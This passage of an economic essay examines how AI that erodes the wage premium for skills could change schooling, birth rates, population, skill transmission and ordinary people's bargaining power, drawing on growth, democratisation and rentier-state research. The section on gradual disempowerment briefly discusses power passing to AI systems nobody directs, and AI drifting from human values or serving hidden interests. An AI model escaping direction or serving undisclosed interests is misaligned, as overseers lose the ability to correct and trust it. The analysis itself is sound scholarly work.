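Parents who spend less on tutoring are most likely to put the money into property, and Chinese families already shift savings between housing and schooling. When large cities restricted house purchases, buyers turned to nearby cities without restrictions. Niu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) find that families in those cities then invested less in their children's education, apparently because they were speculating on housing. *The Effect of House Prices on Fertility* (2025) studies the same restrictions and finds that births fell where prices rose. The fall came from rural people who did not own a home in the city, especially in places with many more men than women, where owning one seems to help a man marry. If parents put their tutoring money into flats for their sons, births could therefore fall even though schooling had become cheaper.

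The contest seems most likely to fade in Case C, where losing it would cost little, and most likely to survive in Case B, where one of the few good jobs or a share in the right company would separate comfort from poverty. Case A falls in between, because equal wages would end competition for pay but not for homes. Several observations would help to show which forecast was coming true:

| What to watch as the average skill premium falls | If the contest ends | If the contest moves |
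|---|---|---|
| Pay gap between the best graduate jobs and ordinary ones | Shrinks | Stays wide or grows |
| Applicants per place at the most selective universities | Fall | Rise, even if total enrolment falls |
| Extra cost of a home near a sought-after school | Falls | Falls, while parents put more into homes for their children |
| How people get the remaining well-paid jobs | Little change | More often through family and friends |
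| Births among families that used to spend most on tutoring | Rise | Stay the same or fall |

Some of these signs could mislead if taken alone. Selective colleges may get fewer applicants simply because there are fewer 18-year-olds, and births can rise for other reasons, as they already are in South Korea. A clearer sign that competition between parents was ending would be if tutoring fell first among families whose children were aiming for jobs that had just lost their wage premium to AI, and those families then had more children without spending the savings on property.

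## Projecting skills and population over several generations

The birth rates estimated so far are for one set of parents. If their children and grandchildren made similar choices, the effects would compound. About 2.1 births per woman replace a generation, so at a rate of F each generation is F/2.1 times the size of the one before. After three generations, or roughly ninety years,

size = starting size × (F/2.1)³

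The table applies this to today's American rate, to the estimates for the three cases, and to the much higher figures from the earlier model.

| Situation | Births per woman | People three generations later, per 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rate | 1.57 | 42 |
| Case A | 1.5–1.7 | 36–53 |
| Case B, prices unchanged | 0.8–1.2 | 6–19 |
| Case B, prices 60% lower | 1.2–1.6 | 19–44 |
| Case C, payments to adults only | 1.6–2.0 | 44–86 |
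| Case C, children's costs also covered | 1.7–2.2 | 53–115 |
| Earlier model, Case A | 3.7 | About 550 |
| Earlier model, Case C | 8.0 | About 5,500 |

A fertility rate of 0.8 children per woman produces a next generation half as large as a rate of 1.6. After three generations the difference is eightfold. For every 100 people in the starting generation, there would be about 6 at the lower rate and 44 at the higher one.

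Migration can outweigh this arithmetic in a single country. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) gives the United States and Western Europe almost the same birth rate, 1.57 and 1.54, but projects that by 2100 the American population will grow by 22% and the Western European population will shrink by 7%. Immigration probably explains most of the gap, though it cannot add to the world's population. Total population also falls later than births do, because the large older generations take decades to die. This is one reason the paper projects that South Korea, with a birth rate of 0.72, will lose 57% of its people by 2100, whereas under the formula a generation would shrink by more than 90% in that time.

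Longer lives would slow the decline further. Suppose nobody died, but women still had 1.6 children each at the usual ages. Each generation would be 76% the size of the one before, and all the generations together would total about 4.2 times the first. The population would grow for a long time and then level off.

Groups that pass on a preference for large families could reverse the decline. Suppose 5% of people belong to a group averaging 4 births per woman, everyone else averages 1.5, and all children have as many children as is typical of their parents' group. The overall average starts at about 1.6, and the population shrinks by a third over two generations. By the third generation, the two groups are equal in size, the overall average is 2.75, and the population is growing again. But if half the group's children adopted the majority's habits, the group would not grow.

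Birth rates also don't stay constant for ninety years. Sumner points out in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that China's birth rate rose after the one-child policy began in 1980, and that births fell steeply a few years after it ended. The table shows what each rate would lead to if it lasted; it is not a forecast.

### How incomes outgrew population

For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. English wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300. Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798: when incomes rise above subsistence, people have more surviving children. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so the larger population brings incomes back down.

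In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, final version 2000), Galor and Weil explain how some countries escaped stagnation. Economists call their approach unified growth theory because one model covers both the centuries of stagnation and the growth that followed. In the model, technology improves faster when there are more people and when they are better educated. Faster change makes schooling more valuable, since children can no longer learn all they need by watching their parents. But parents don't invest in schooling until technology is changing faster than some threshold.

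For thousands of years, technology changed too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile. Each improvement let the population grow a little, and the larger population produced improvements slightly faster. Eventually technology was changing fast enough that parents began to educate their children. Those children advanced technology faster still, which raised the return to schooling again.

Births rose at first, because families near subsistence could afford more children. Once incomes were high enough, parents had fewer children and spent more time educating each one, which is the quantity–quality trade-off. Technology could then grow faster than population, and incomes kept rising. The English figures fit this sequence. People born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and those born in 1897–1906 averaged 9.1. Births per 1,000 women aged 15–44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first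 decade of the twentieth century. The rival explanations for smaller families fit the same dates, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to schooling.

### Whether the process could run backwards

In Galor and Weil's model, rapid technological change raises the return to education. AI would speed up that change, so the model on its own predicts more schooling. Galor and Weil accept that technology that reduces the need for skill would weaken this effect. In Cases A, B and C, AI removes the effect, and technology advances rapidly while schooling earns nothing. Parents would then stop paying for education and have more children, as in the earlier model. But incomes would not have to fall back to subsistence, because technology would no longer depend on educated people.

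Even the rise in births is doubtful. In England between 1551 and 1801, more people married when wages were high, and births followed. Marriage and sex now lead less directly to children than they did in Malthus's time. Hannusch and Yum report that only about 6% of unmarried women had premarital sex in 1900, compared with roughly three-quarters of young American women by the 2000s. But contraception lets couples decide whether a pregnancy follows. Women are also much freer to refuse another child. A lower skill premium would not remove that freedom, although a woman with no income of her own might find it harder to use.

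In a Malthusian economy, workers grew the food, so an extra person added at least something to output. In Case C, machines produce nearly everything, so an extra person adds almost nothing to output but still receives the transfer. If the money for transfers stopped growing, each person's payment would shrink as the population grew.

In the earlier model, if the total paid out in Case C stayed fixed, each adult's transfer would shrink as the population grew. Births would fall from eight per couple to replacement once the transfer had shrunk from 0.9 of a full career's earnings today to about 0.16. By then, the population would be five and a half times its original size, and an adult's full income would be about a quarter of today's. Most of the growth would happen within two generations. If scarce land doubled the cost of the goods and housing each child needs, the population would stop growing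 at 2.3 times its original size.

These limits are far off at realistic birth rates. At 2.2 births per woman, the highest estimate for Case C, the population grows by less than 0.2% a year, and output needs to grow only slightly faster for the transfer to keep rising. In the example with the high-fertility group, population growth reaches about 0.9% a year after three generations and would continue to increase. Land for housing would probably run short before food did.

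### When fewer graduates raise graduates' pay

If fewer people study, skilled workers become scarce, which can restore their wages under the earlier formula for relative pay. Suppose AI reduces demand for graduates until their wage premium is only 10%, a relative pay of 1.10. If the relative number of graduates then halves and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1.6, relative pay is multiplied by 2^(1/1.6), or 1.54, and the premium recovers to 70%. With σ = 4, it recovers only to 31%.

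A 70% premium would attract students back, so the premium would settle somewhere in between. But the adjustment is slow, because each year's school-leavers replace only about a fortieth of the workforce. Suppose 40% of workers are graduates and the share among new workers drops to 25%, which halves the ratio of graduates to non-graduates among new workers. After ten years, this raises graduates' relative pay by only about 10%. The full 54% rise takes forty years. A student choosing a course during the slump would have to foresee a shortage that might not arrive until mid-career.

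If AI is a perfect substitute for skilled workers, a shortage of them, however severe, cannot raise their pay above the cost of using AI. Scarcity would still raise pay for work that AI could not do or that customers wanted a person to do.

### How people might lose skills

Where that correction fails, nothing in the labour market stops skills from declining. If college attendance fell to half of today's rate, then in three generations there would be 22 graduates for every 100 now at 1.6 births per woman, and three at 0.8. Fewer students would also need fewer teachers, so common subjects could continue much as before. Rare subjects are more vulnerable, because a field with 200 specialists today would have 44 left at the higher birth rate and about six at the lower, perhaps too few to train replacements in every branch.

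People learn many skills by practicing alongside someone who already has them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this "tacit" knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Novices do routine work for an expert, learn the expert's methods, and later train novices of their own. Automating the routine work raises output immediately but can slow the spread of the best methods.

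Suppose an expert with a skill of 100 used to train four novices, who all reached 100. If a machine now does half of the novices' routine work, the expert needs only two of them. The other two find jobs with an expert whose skill is 60 and reach only 60, so the next generation's average skill is 80. Every novice still has a job, so employment figures would not show the loss. The displaced novices would pay to train with the better expert, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a bank cannot repossess skills. Novices used to provide labour in exchange for training, but the machine has made that labour less valuable.

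If AI saved experts enough supervision time, they could instead run larger operations and train more people. Ide thinks the early evidence on young workers fits a loss of training places better, but there is little direct evidence on who now learns from whom. The model also assumes that expertise still raises wages. If it did not, novices would have no financial reason to accept low wages in exchange for training, and the decline could be faster.

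Children also learn skills from their parents, and a parent who never studied algebra cannot help a child with it. If each generation passed on 80% of what it knew and nothing replaced the lost 20%, about half of the original knowledge would remain after three generations.

AI tutors could make up much of the rest. They could teach algebra to both parent and child, and keep a subject available even if no human had taught it for fifty years. But even with free lessons, a student would still have to put in the 1,000 hours that a subject might take to master. AI tutors may also be better at teaching written rules than at passing on what a surgeon learns in the operating theatre.

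People would probably keep the skills they enjoy or use every day, such as reading. Millions still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. Far fewer people can navigate by the stars, which satellites made unnecessary for most travellers, and tax accounting would probably become uncommon too.

### Fewer young workers and more machines

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) find in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that places with lower birth rates have had faster growth in income per worker over the past seven decades, although many economists expect a shrinking, ageing population to reduce growth.

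They compare 107 countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020, starting when people born in 1950 were old enough to work. They control for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older workers in 1970. A country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% (23 log points) higher output per working-age adult by 2020. Its total output was no lower, even though it had fewer workers. They also compare 722 American local labour markets, where one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. In both comparisons, the difference appears only after the smaller generation reaches working age, as expected if births are the cause.

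The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers control for education, urbanisation and continent together, the country estimate drops from 23 log points to 4, and the remaining 4 could easily be due to chance. The American estimate drops from 15 to 7 but remains statistically significant.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the growth to machines and software that firms adopted because young workers were scarce. Countries with lower birth rates shifted towards high-tech exports and took out a larger share of their patents in computing and labour-intensive industries. The results for automation patents are similar but weaker. More schooling does not explain the growth. Across countries, lower birth rates went with slightly less schooling, the opposite of what the quantity–quality trade-off predicts. In the American areas, lower birth rates went with more college graduates, but the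 increase was too small to explain much of the rise in wages.

Deaths in the Second World War provide another test. Military deaths removed mostly young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. Among 31 countries, losing 1% of the population in military deaths was associated with about 9 log points higher income per person in 1985, while the same loss in civilian deaths was associated with 3.6 log points lower income, though the civilian result is not statistically significant. This suggests that a shortage of young workers matters more than a smaller population. But the sample is small, and some countries that lost many soldiers may have grown quickly for other reasons, such as postwar rebuilding.

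The researchers also work out when a shortage of workers can raise total output. In their model,

% change in output from 1% more workers = labour share × (1 − a/b)

Here *a* measures how strongly better technology lowers the value of an extra worker, and *b* measures how quickly the gains from further improvements in technology shrink. If *a* is larger than *b*, the bracket is negative and fewer workers mean more output. Without a response from technology, the bracket equals 1. One fewer birth per 100 people left countries with about 16% fewer people of working age after fifty years, so with a labour share of 0.6, output would have fallen by 9.6%. The researchers estimate that productivity rose by 15 log points, more than offsetting this fall.

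AI could make the loss small even without such a response. If labour's share of income fell to 5%, a 16% fall in the number of workers would reduce output by less than 1%. Over three generations at 1.6 births per woman, the number of workers would fall by 56%, output would fall by about 4%, and output per person would more than double. The extra income would go to the remaining people only if they owned the machines or received transfers.

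In the American areas, the scarcity of workers also raised wages. It would raise them much less in Cases B and C, where the price of machines limits pay. Firms would also have less reason to replace workers whose wages were already low.

These results may also not apply to the whole world. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that people are customers as well as workers, so a smaller population gives firms less reason to invest in new machines. A country with few births can still sell to its neighbours, but if every country shrinks, there are fewer customers everywhere. Comparing countries cannot reveal that effect. The coming declines are also much larger than past ones. According to MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), China's working-age population could drop from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

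### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A country can find ideas abroad as well as customers, but a worldwide fall in births would leave fewer people to come up with them. In the simplest version of the model in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If income per person grows by 1% this year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth slows to 0.99% next year, then 0.98%, and so on. Future growth adds up to 100 log points, so income levels off at about 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

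The outlook is worse if new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones then uses

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ / A^β

where N is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. λ measures how much extra people speed up discovery, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. With values based on studies of research productivity, income levels off only 60–90% above today's. A rate of 1.6 births per woman shrinks the population by about 0.9% a year, close to Jones's example. At 0.8 births, the decline is about 3.2% a year, and the same formula gives a final gain of only 25–35%.

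Knowledge might also be lost. Jones describes economist Michael Kremer's account of Tasmania, where a small population had less technology after thousands of years than it started with. In Jones's model, living standards would fall if knowledge decayed at a steady rate while the population shrank. If society waits to encourage births until productivity growth is below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy in the model leads to an Empty Planet, because so much knowledge already exists that extra people add little to it.

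Acemoglu and colleagues regard their findings as evidence against models in which larger populations drive growth. That seems too strong a conclusion about Jones's model, because a country with few births can import ideas from countries with many, and sell to them. It could therefore grow fast even while discovery slows worldwide.

AI that does research weakens Jones's argument much more. If AI can replace human researchers, N includes both people and AI, so it can grow while the number of people falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to AI researchers. It finds that a decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace, using what it calls a conservative estimate of their growth. Jones also mentions AI as a way growth could continue with fewer people.

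How far AI could raise growth depends on the parts of research it cannot speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which a few slow steps, such as an experiment that takes years even if AI can design it in minutes, hold back the whole process. It also describes a model in which growth accelerates without limit despite such steps, provided automation advances quickly enough.

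If the slow steps needed human experts, the falls in population and skill would both matter, and 22 graduates for every 100 today might be too few. But a shortage of experts would raise their pay, giving some families a reason again to educate their children for this work. The response might still be too small, because a discovery benefits many people who never pay the researcher, and training enough replacements could take decades. Governments that expected to need human scientists would therefore have reason to keep paying for their training even while the wage reward was low.

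## Working out the effect on people's bargaining power

Governments might go on training scientists even if skill no longer raised wages, but they would need a reason to. In the past they had one, because employers and rulers depended on what ordinary people could do. When people refused to cooperate, employers lost output and rulers lost workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could weaken people's bargaining power with both, though not necessarily at the same time, since someone no employer needs may still have a vote.

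### Bargaining at work

Suppose a worker produces 100 for an employer and could earn 40 elsewhere. Any wage between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than if they parted. Working together creates a gain of 60, and if they split it equally, the worker earns 40 + 30 = 70.

Now suppose AI can do the same job for 50. If the worker leaves, the employer no longer loses 100 of output, only the 50 that AI costs. The gain from employing the worker shrinks to 10, and an equal split gives a wage of 45, although the worker is as productive as before. In general,

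wage = pay elsewhere + worker's share × (most the employer would pay − pay elsewhere)

| | Most the employer would pay | Pay elsewhere | Wage with an equal split | Wage if a union wins three-quarters of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| AI does the job for 50 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 47.50 |
| AI also cuts pay elsewhere to 20 | 50 | 20 | 35 | 42.50 |
| AI does the job for 30, and pay elsewhere is 20 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 27.50 |

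The union adds 15 to the wage without AI, but only 2.50 when AI can do the job for 50. The cost of AI sets the same ceiling on pay as in Restrepo's model, and bargaining affects only how far below that ceiling the wage settles. A public transfer would help workers hold out for longer, but it could not raise their wage above 50.

Some workers would gain bargaining power before they lost it. Restrepo expects that if automation advances in jumps, workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do will earn large temporary premiums. For example, if AI did everything needed to build a power station except the final wiring, a few hundred electricians could hold up the whole project. Their advantage would last until a robot could do the wiring.

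The same reasoning applies to a general strike. If labour's share of income is 60%, a standard production formula implies that output falls by about a third when half the workforce walks out, and a sudden walkout would probably do more damage than that. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in his model economy, where the output of people and the output of machines simply add together. If labour's share had fallen to 5% there, losing half the workforce would reduce output by 2.5%.

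### Why industrialists wanted schools

*Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) argues that English industrialists supported public schooling because it protected their profits. As they bought more machines, each new one added less to output unless skilled people ran it. One person can absorb only so much education, so employers gained most when education was spread across many people. Tax-funded schools solved the problem that poor parents could not borrow to pay for school and no firm wanted to train workers who might leave for a rival. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the 1860s that a manufacturer who set up schools would do it so "that others may reap the benefit".

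The timing fits this account. In 1841 only 4.9% of male workers had jobs that strictly required them to read and write. By the 1860s British manufacturers worried about foreign competition, and at the Paris Exhibition of 1867 Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of goods. Parliament made the state responsible for elementary schooling in 1870, fourteen years before working-class men became the majority of voters in most industrial counties, so workers did not win schools by outvoting the rich. The share of children aged 5–14 in primary school rose from 25% in 1870 to 74% in 1900.

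Galor and Moav also test the idea using the 1902 vote that created state secondary schools. Of 562 members of parliament, 221 voted for the bill, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. Members from counties with more jobs in skill-intensive industries were more likely to support it. The link holds after controlling for income and religion, but adding party as a control weakens it, and it is then statistically significant only by a loose standard. Controlling for party may hide part of the effect, because these counties also elected more Conservatives, who mostly backed the bill.

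The vote is weaker evidence than the timing. The bill gave the Church of England a role in education, so many MPs voted on religious grounds. By 1902 most voters were workers, and an MP from an engineering town may have been trying to please parents who wanted a secondary school for their children, regardless of what factory owners wanted.

Schooling also spread in places where industrialists did little to promote it. Prussia made it compulsory in the eighteenth century, well before it had much industry, mainly to unify the state. In the United States, local communities paid for schools, and employers had little reason to lobby for them because workers could move to another county. Secondary enrolment there still grew 70-fold between 1870 and 1950. So governments and communities might keep schools open even after AI removed employers' need for skill. However, a government that wants schools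 mainly to produce loyal citizens has little reason to teach students to question officials.

Landowners may be a better guide than industrialists to what the owners of AI would want. Galor, Moav and Vollrath, in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions*, find that concentrated landownership held back public spending on education. A large landowner gained little from farm labourers who could read and risked losing them to the towns. Frederick II of Prussia worried in 1779 that country people who learned too much would run off to become secretaries. An owner of data centres would not mind losing workers, but would have as little reason to pay for their schooling.

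### How the threat of revolt won votes

Poor people also gained power because the rich feared revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to prevent it. Paying the poor would have been simpler, but they had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

Suppose the poor can organise a serious revolt in only one year out of ten. If the rich promise them 20 a year but pay only when a revolt threatens, the poor receive 2 a year on average. If the poor use a year of strength to win the vote, they can elect a government that pays 20 every year, including the years when they cannot revolt.

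European history offers some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the months before the 1831 election. It counts the riots within 10 km of each of 244 constituencies and relates them to the share of seats that supporters of electoral reform won there. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

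How much the riots mattered is less certain. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh points out that the conclusion rests on estimates two to five times larger than those from a simple comparison, and attributes the gap to the statistical method. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) find that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest also influenced how members of parliament voted on reform in March 1831. The act left most workers without a vote, since only 13% of people of voting age had one afterwards.

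People do not need jobs to revolt, so the threat of revolt could still give them power after a collapse in wages. That threat would be much weaker if machines did the work of soldiers and police, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have to avoid angering the families they recruit from. New weapons also shifted this balance in the past. Only a small elite could fight with bronze, which was scarce. Iron was common enough to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread.

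Democracy can also be reversed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the rich have more reason to support a coup when democracy redistributes more of their income, so very unequal countries are less likely to stay democratic. In Case C, $100,000 of a couple's $120,000 yearly income is a transfer. The owners of AI would have far more to gain from ending democracy in that case than in a country where most people live on wages.

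### How AI could reduce people's influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any AI system trying to take it. People influence both by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work that keeps them running. The influence that comes from work is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human workers.

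The process begins when firms that hand work to AI undercut firms that don't, which pushes wages down. Household spending is now about 70% of American GDP, and as that share drops, businesses have less reason to make what households want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they lose less when people are unskilled or unhealthy. AI takes over policing, administration and the drafting of laws, which leaves fewer officials who could refuse an order. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes each of these changes harder to stop.

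Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of what the economy produces. Suppose households start with half of all output, their income grows by 3% a year, and output grows by 18%, as in one of the simulations described earlier. After twenty years they are 80% richer but receive only about 3% of output. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

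People might keep their rights as consumers and citizens, and AI could make those rights easier to use, for example by giving a poor tenant as good a lawyer as the landlord's. But a boycott only hurts firms if the people boycotting have money to spend, and households that made up 3% of spending could not hurt many firms. Legal rights need courts that can make companies and governments obey, and laws that people can understand, or at least AI advisers that work for the person asking and not for the other side.

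Case C has a particular weakness in this account. If wages collapse and the government pays everyone a transfer, people receive money from the government instead of funding it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the transfer solves an economic problem by making people depend more on the state just as the state depends less on them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by starting with companies. In their account, firms first stop hiring juniors, then cut middle managers, and finally use AI for senior work too. Software companies have offered engineers free meals and laundry because they badly needed engineers, and would stop once they no longer did. Governments likewise pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. When AI produces most of the income, spending on people no longer brings in revenue. A government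 that taxed AI heavily to support its population might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more computers. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

Drago and Laine mostly expect power to go to the people and governments that control AI, while Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively directs. For a household with no capital, the early stages would look much the same in both scenarios.

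Votes are the most obvious safeguard because they do not depend on wages. Pensioners show that people can have political influence without earning anything, since politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers expect to draw a pension later. Votes could protect a whole population without wages only if a government that lost an election left office even when it commanded machine soldiers. The winners would also have to be able to tax companies that could build their next data centre abroad, and voters would have to understand enough of what AI was doing to know when to object.

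*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a serious gap in those scenarios, because people have the most influence near the beginning, when workers who see their jobs disappearing can still strike and vote for taxes or limits on AI. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about the nineteenth century, these workers should demand something that will outlast their influence, such as shares or a constitutional right to an income, which would be much more useful than a one-off payment.

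### Evidence from states that live on oil

In a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. These countries are the closest existing test of what happens when a state needs its population less. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of revenue that comes from company taxes, which was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

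Those figures also show the limits of the test. Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, yet Norway is among the richest countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Resource dependence alone cannot explain that difference. Norway also gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so its government still needs productive citizens in a way that a government in Case C would not.

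Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had earlier tracked individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the money. If they are right, the danger is greatest where a government receives AI income directly. A country whose AI came from foreign companies might have little income to share.

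The evidence on schooling is also mixed. In 2001 Thorvaldur Gylfason reported that school enrolment tends to be lower in countries where natural resources make up a larger share of national wealth, but in 2006 Jean-Philippe Stijns found that mineral wealth was associated with more education. The disagreement is probably due in part to how resource wealth was measured, because resources make up a large share of wealth in any country that has little other wealth. Neither result suggests that governments with resource income always stop paying for schools.

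Norway and the Gulf monarchies both used oil money to raise living standards, but for different reasons. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials since independence in 1905, long before it found oil, and voters could punish a government that wasted the money. According to Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine describe, Gulf rulers built generous welfare states when they faced credible threats of revolt.

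Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received just over $8,000 in resource income per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Autocrats with similar resource income can therefore treat their people very differently, depending partly on how much they fear their people.

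Case C could resemble either Norway or Oman. The transfer might be the same size in both, but Norwegians could vote out a government that cut it, while Omanis would have to rely on their ruler's goodwill or fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Income from AI might reduce governments' need for people more than oil income does. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to prepare its citizens for other work, and even a very rich oil state needs human soldiers and officials. But oil income is easier to share in one respect, because an oil field cannot move to a country with lower taxes, while an AI company can choose where to build.

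### Owning capital instead of earning wages

Norway's state fund is also a model for replacing wages with income from ownership. It invests the country's oil income and is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. If the fund paid out 3% each year, every Norwegian would receive about $9,000. To pay each adult the $50,000 of Case C at the same rate, a fund would need about $1.7 million per adult. If AI raised returns to 10%, $500,000 per adult would be enough.

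Few families could build up that much on their own. Suppose the couple from the first section saved $10,000 a year from 2026 until their daughter turned eighteen in 2042 and earned 5% a year after inflation. They would have about $237,000, which would provide just under $12,000 a year. This would be useful in Case B, where the couple earns $20,000, but it would fall far short of replacing two graduate salaries.

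Broad ownership would therefore have to come mostly from governments, before the owners of AI became powerful enough to prevent it. People would also need to keep their shares. A family that sold them to pay the rent in a bad year would lose the income and any influence over the company. Even if everyone kept their shares, votes usually go by the number of shares held, so a household with a hundredth of the average holding would have about a hundredth of the average influence. Owners also need courts to protect their property, so ownership cannot fully replace political power.

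### When a sensible choice for one family weakens everyone

Families that stop paying for education in Case A, B or C may be making the right choice for themselves. Suppose a degree costs $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the student, including any extra pay and the pleasure of studying. The graduate also learns enough to spot faults in AI systems, which saves other people $60,000. The family would lose $30,000 by paying for the degree, even though society as a whole would gain $30,000.

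The loss could be large if many families made the same choice. If one in 10,000 graduates could examine an advanced AI system and explain what is wrong with it, a country with 50 million graduates would have 5,000 such people. If graduate numbers fell as in the earlier projections, this number would fall to 1,100 or 150 after three generations. If AI companies employed 1,000 of them throughout, the number working elsewhere would fall from 4,000 to 100 in the first projection, and in the second the companies could not fill their own jobs. Courts, regulators and newspapers investigating these companies would then have few experts to consult who did not work for them.

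Expectations could start this decline before AI made the skills unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Families and firms stop training people for work they expect AI to do, so fewer people can do it and employers have to use AI sooner. No student has a reason to take this outcome into account, because one student's choice doesn't change it.

Employing people to check AI would not be enough if they lacked the skill or confidence to disagree with it. Korinek expects some doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer", passing on what AI recommends because their own changes would usually make it worse. That might be good for patients, but it would be a poor way to oversee a government, because officials could approve every decision without being able to tell when the AI was serving someone else's interests. Korinek also argues that only people can decide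 whether AI is acting in line with human values, and that AI could drift away from those values if this judgment were left to it.

The country could avoid this without sending everyone to university. A few thousand scholarships might be enough to maintain a supply of experts, and AI could help ordinary people check what companies and officials told them. But people would need some education to judge which experts or AI advisers to trust. AI advice would also be of limited use if the same company ran both the adviser and the system it was checking.

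Kitson's Leeds manufacturers faced the same conflict between private and collective interest, since whoever paid to train a worker might not get the benefit. They wanted the government to address this because they needed trained workers. AI companies would need some experts too, but would have less reason to pay for independent ones who might find fault with them. The pressure to act would have to come from voters, or from a government worried about losing control itself. Parents who had stopped paying for university might still vote to fund it through taxes, because then everyone would have to contribute.

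### Births, workers and voters

Fewer births would give workers more bargaining power only where employers still needed them, since a shortage of workers cannot push pay above the cost of using AI instead. In politics, more births would mean more voters but also more people sharing the transfer.

The projections for Case C gave between 44 and 115 people after three generations for every 100 today. If the total amount paid out stayed fixed and the number of adults changed in the same proportion, a $50,000 transfer would become about $114,000 with 44 people per 100 and $43,000 with 115. If the total kept pace with rapid economic growth, this difference would matter much less.

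The extra voters would add little to the power of people who live on transfers. If these people already made up 90% of the electorate, doubling their number while the number of owners stayed the same would raise their share to only about 95%, and they could win elections either way. Their difficulty would be getting the result enforced, and a larger crowd would help with that only if the government could not easily control it with machines. Differences in birth rates between groups could matter more, because a group with large families could eventually outvote others on how to spend the money.

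Governments might also stop wanting more births. Many now encourage them partly because they need future taxpayers. At a tax rate of 20%, someone earning $40,000 pays $8,000 a year. In Case C, the same person would earn $10,000, pay $2,000 in tax and receive $50,000 from the government, a net cost of $48,000 a year, or nearly $2.9 million over sixty adult years. A democratic government might gladly pay this because its voters want families. A ruler who needed neither people's work nor their votes could save money by letting the population shrink, and would have little reason to cover the cost of raising children.

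A higher birth rate would come too late to affect the first decisions about who owns AI and who pays tax on it. A child born in 2027 cannot vote until 2045. If governments make these decisions in the 2030s, the voters who influence them will all be people alive today, most of whom still earn a wage or live with someone who does.
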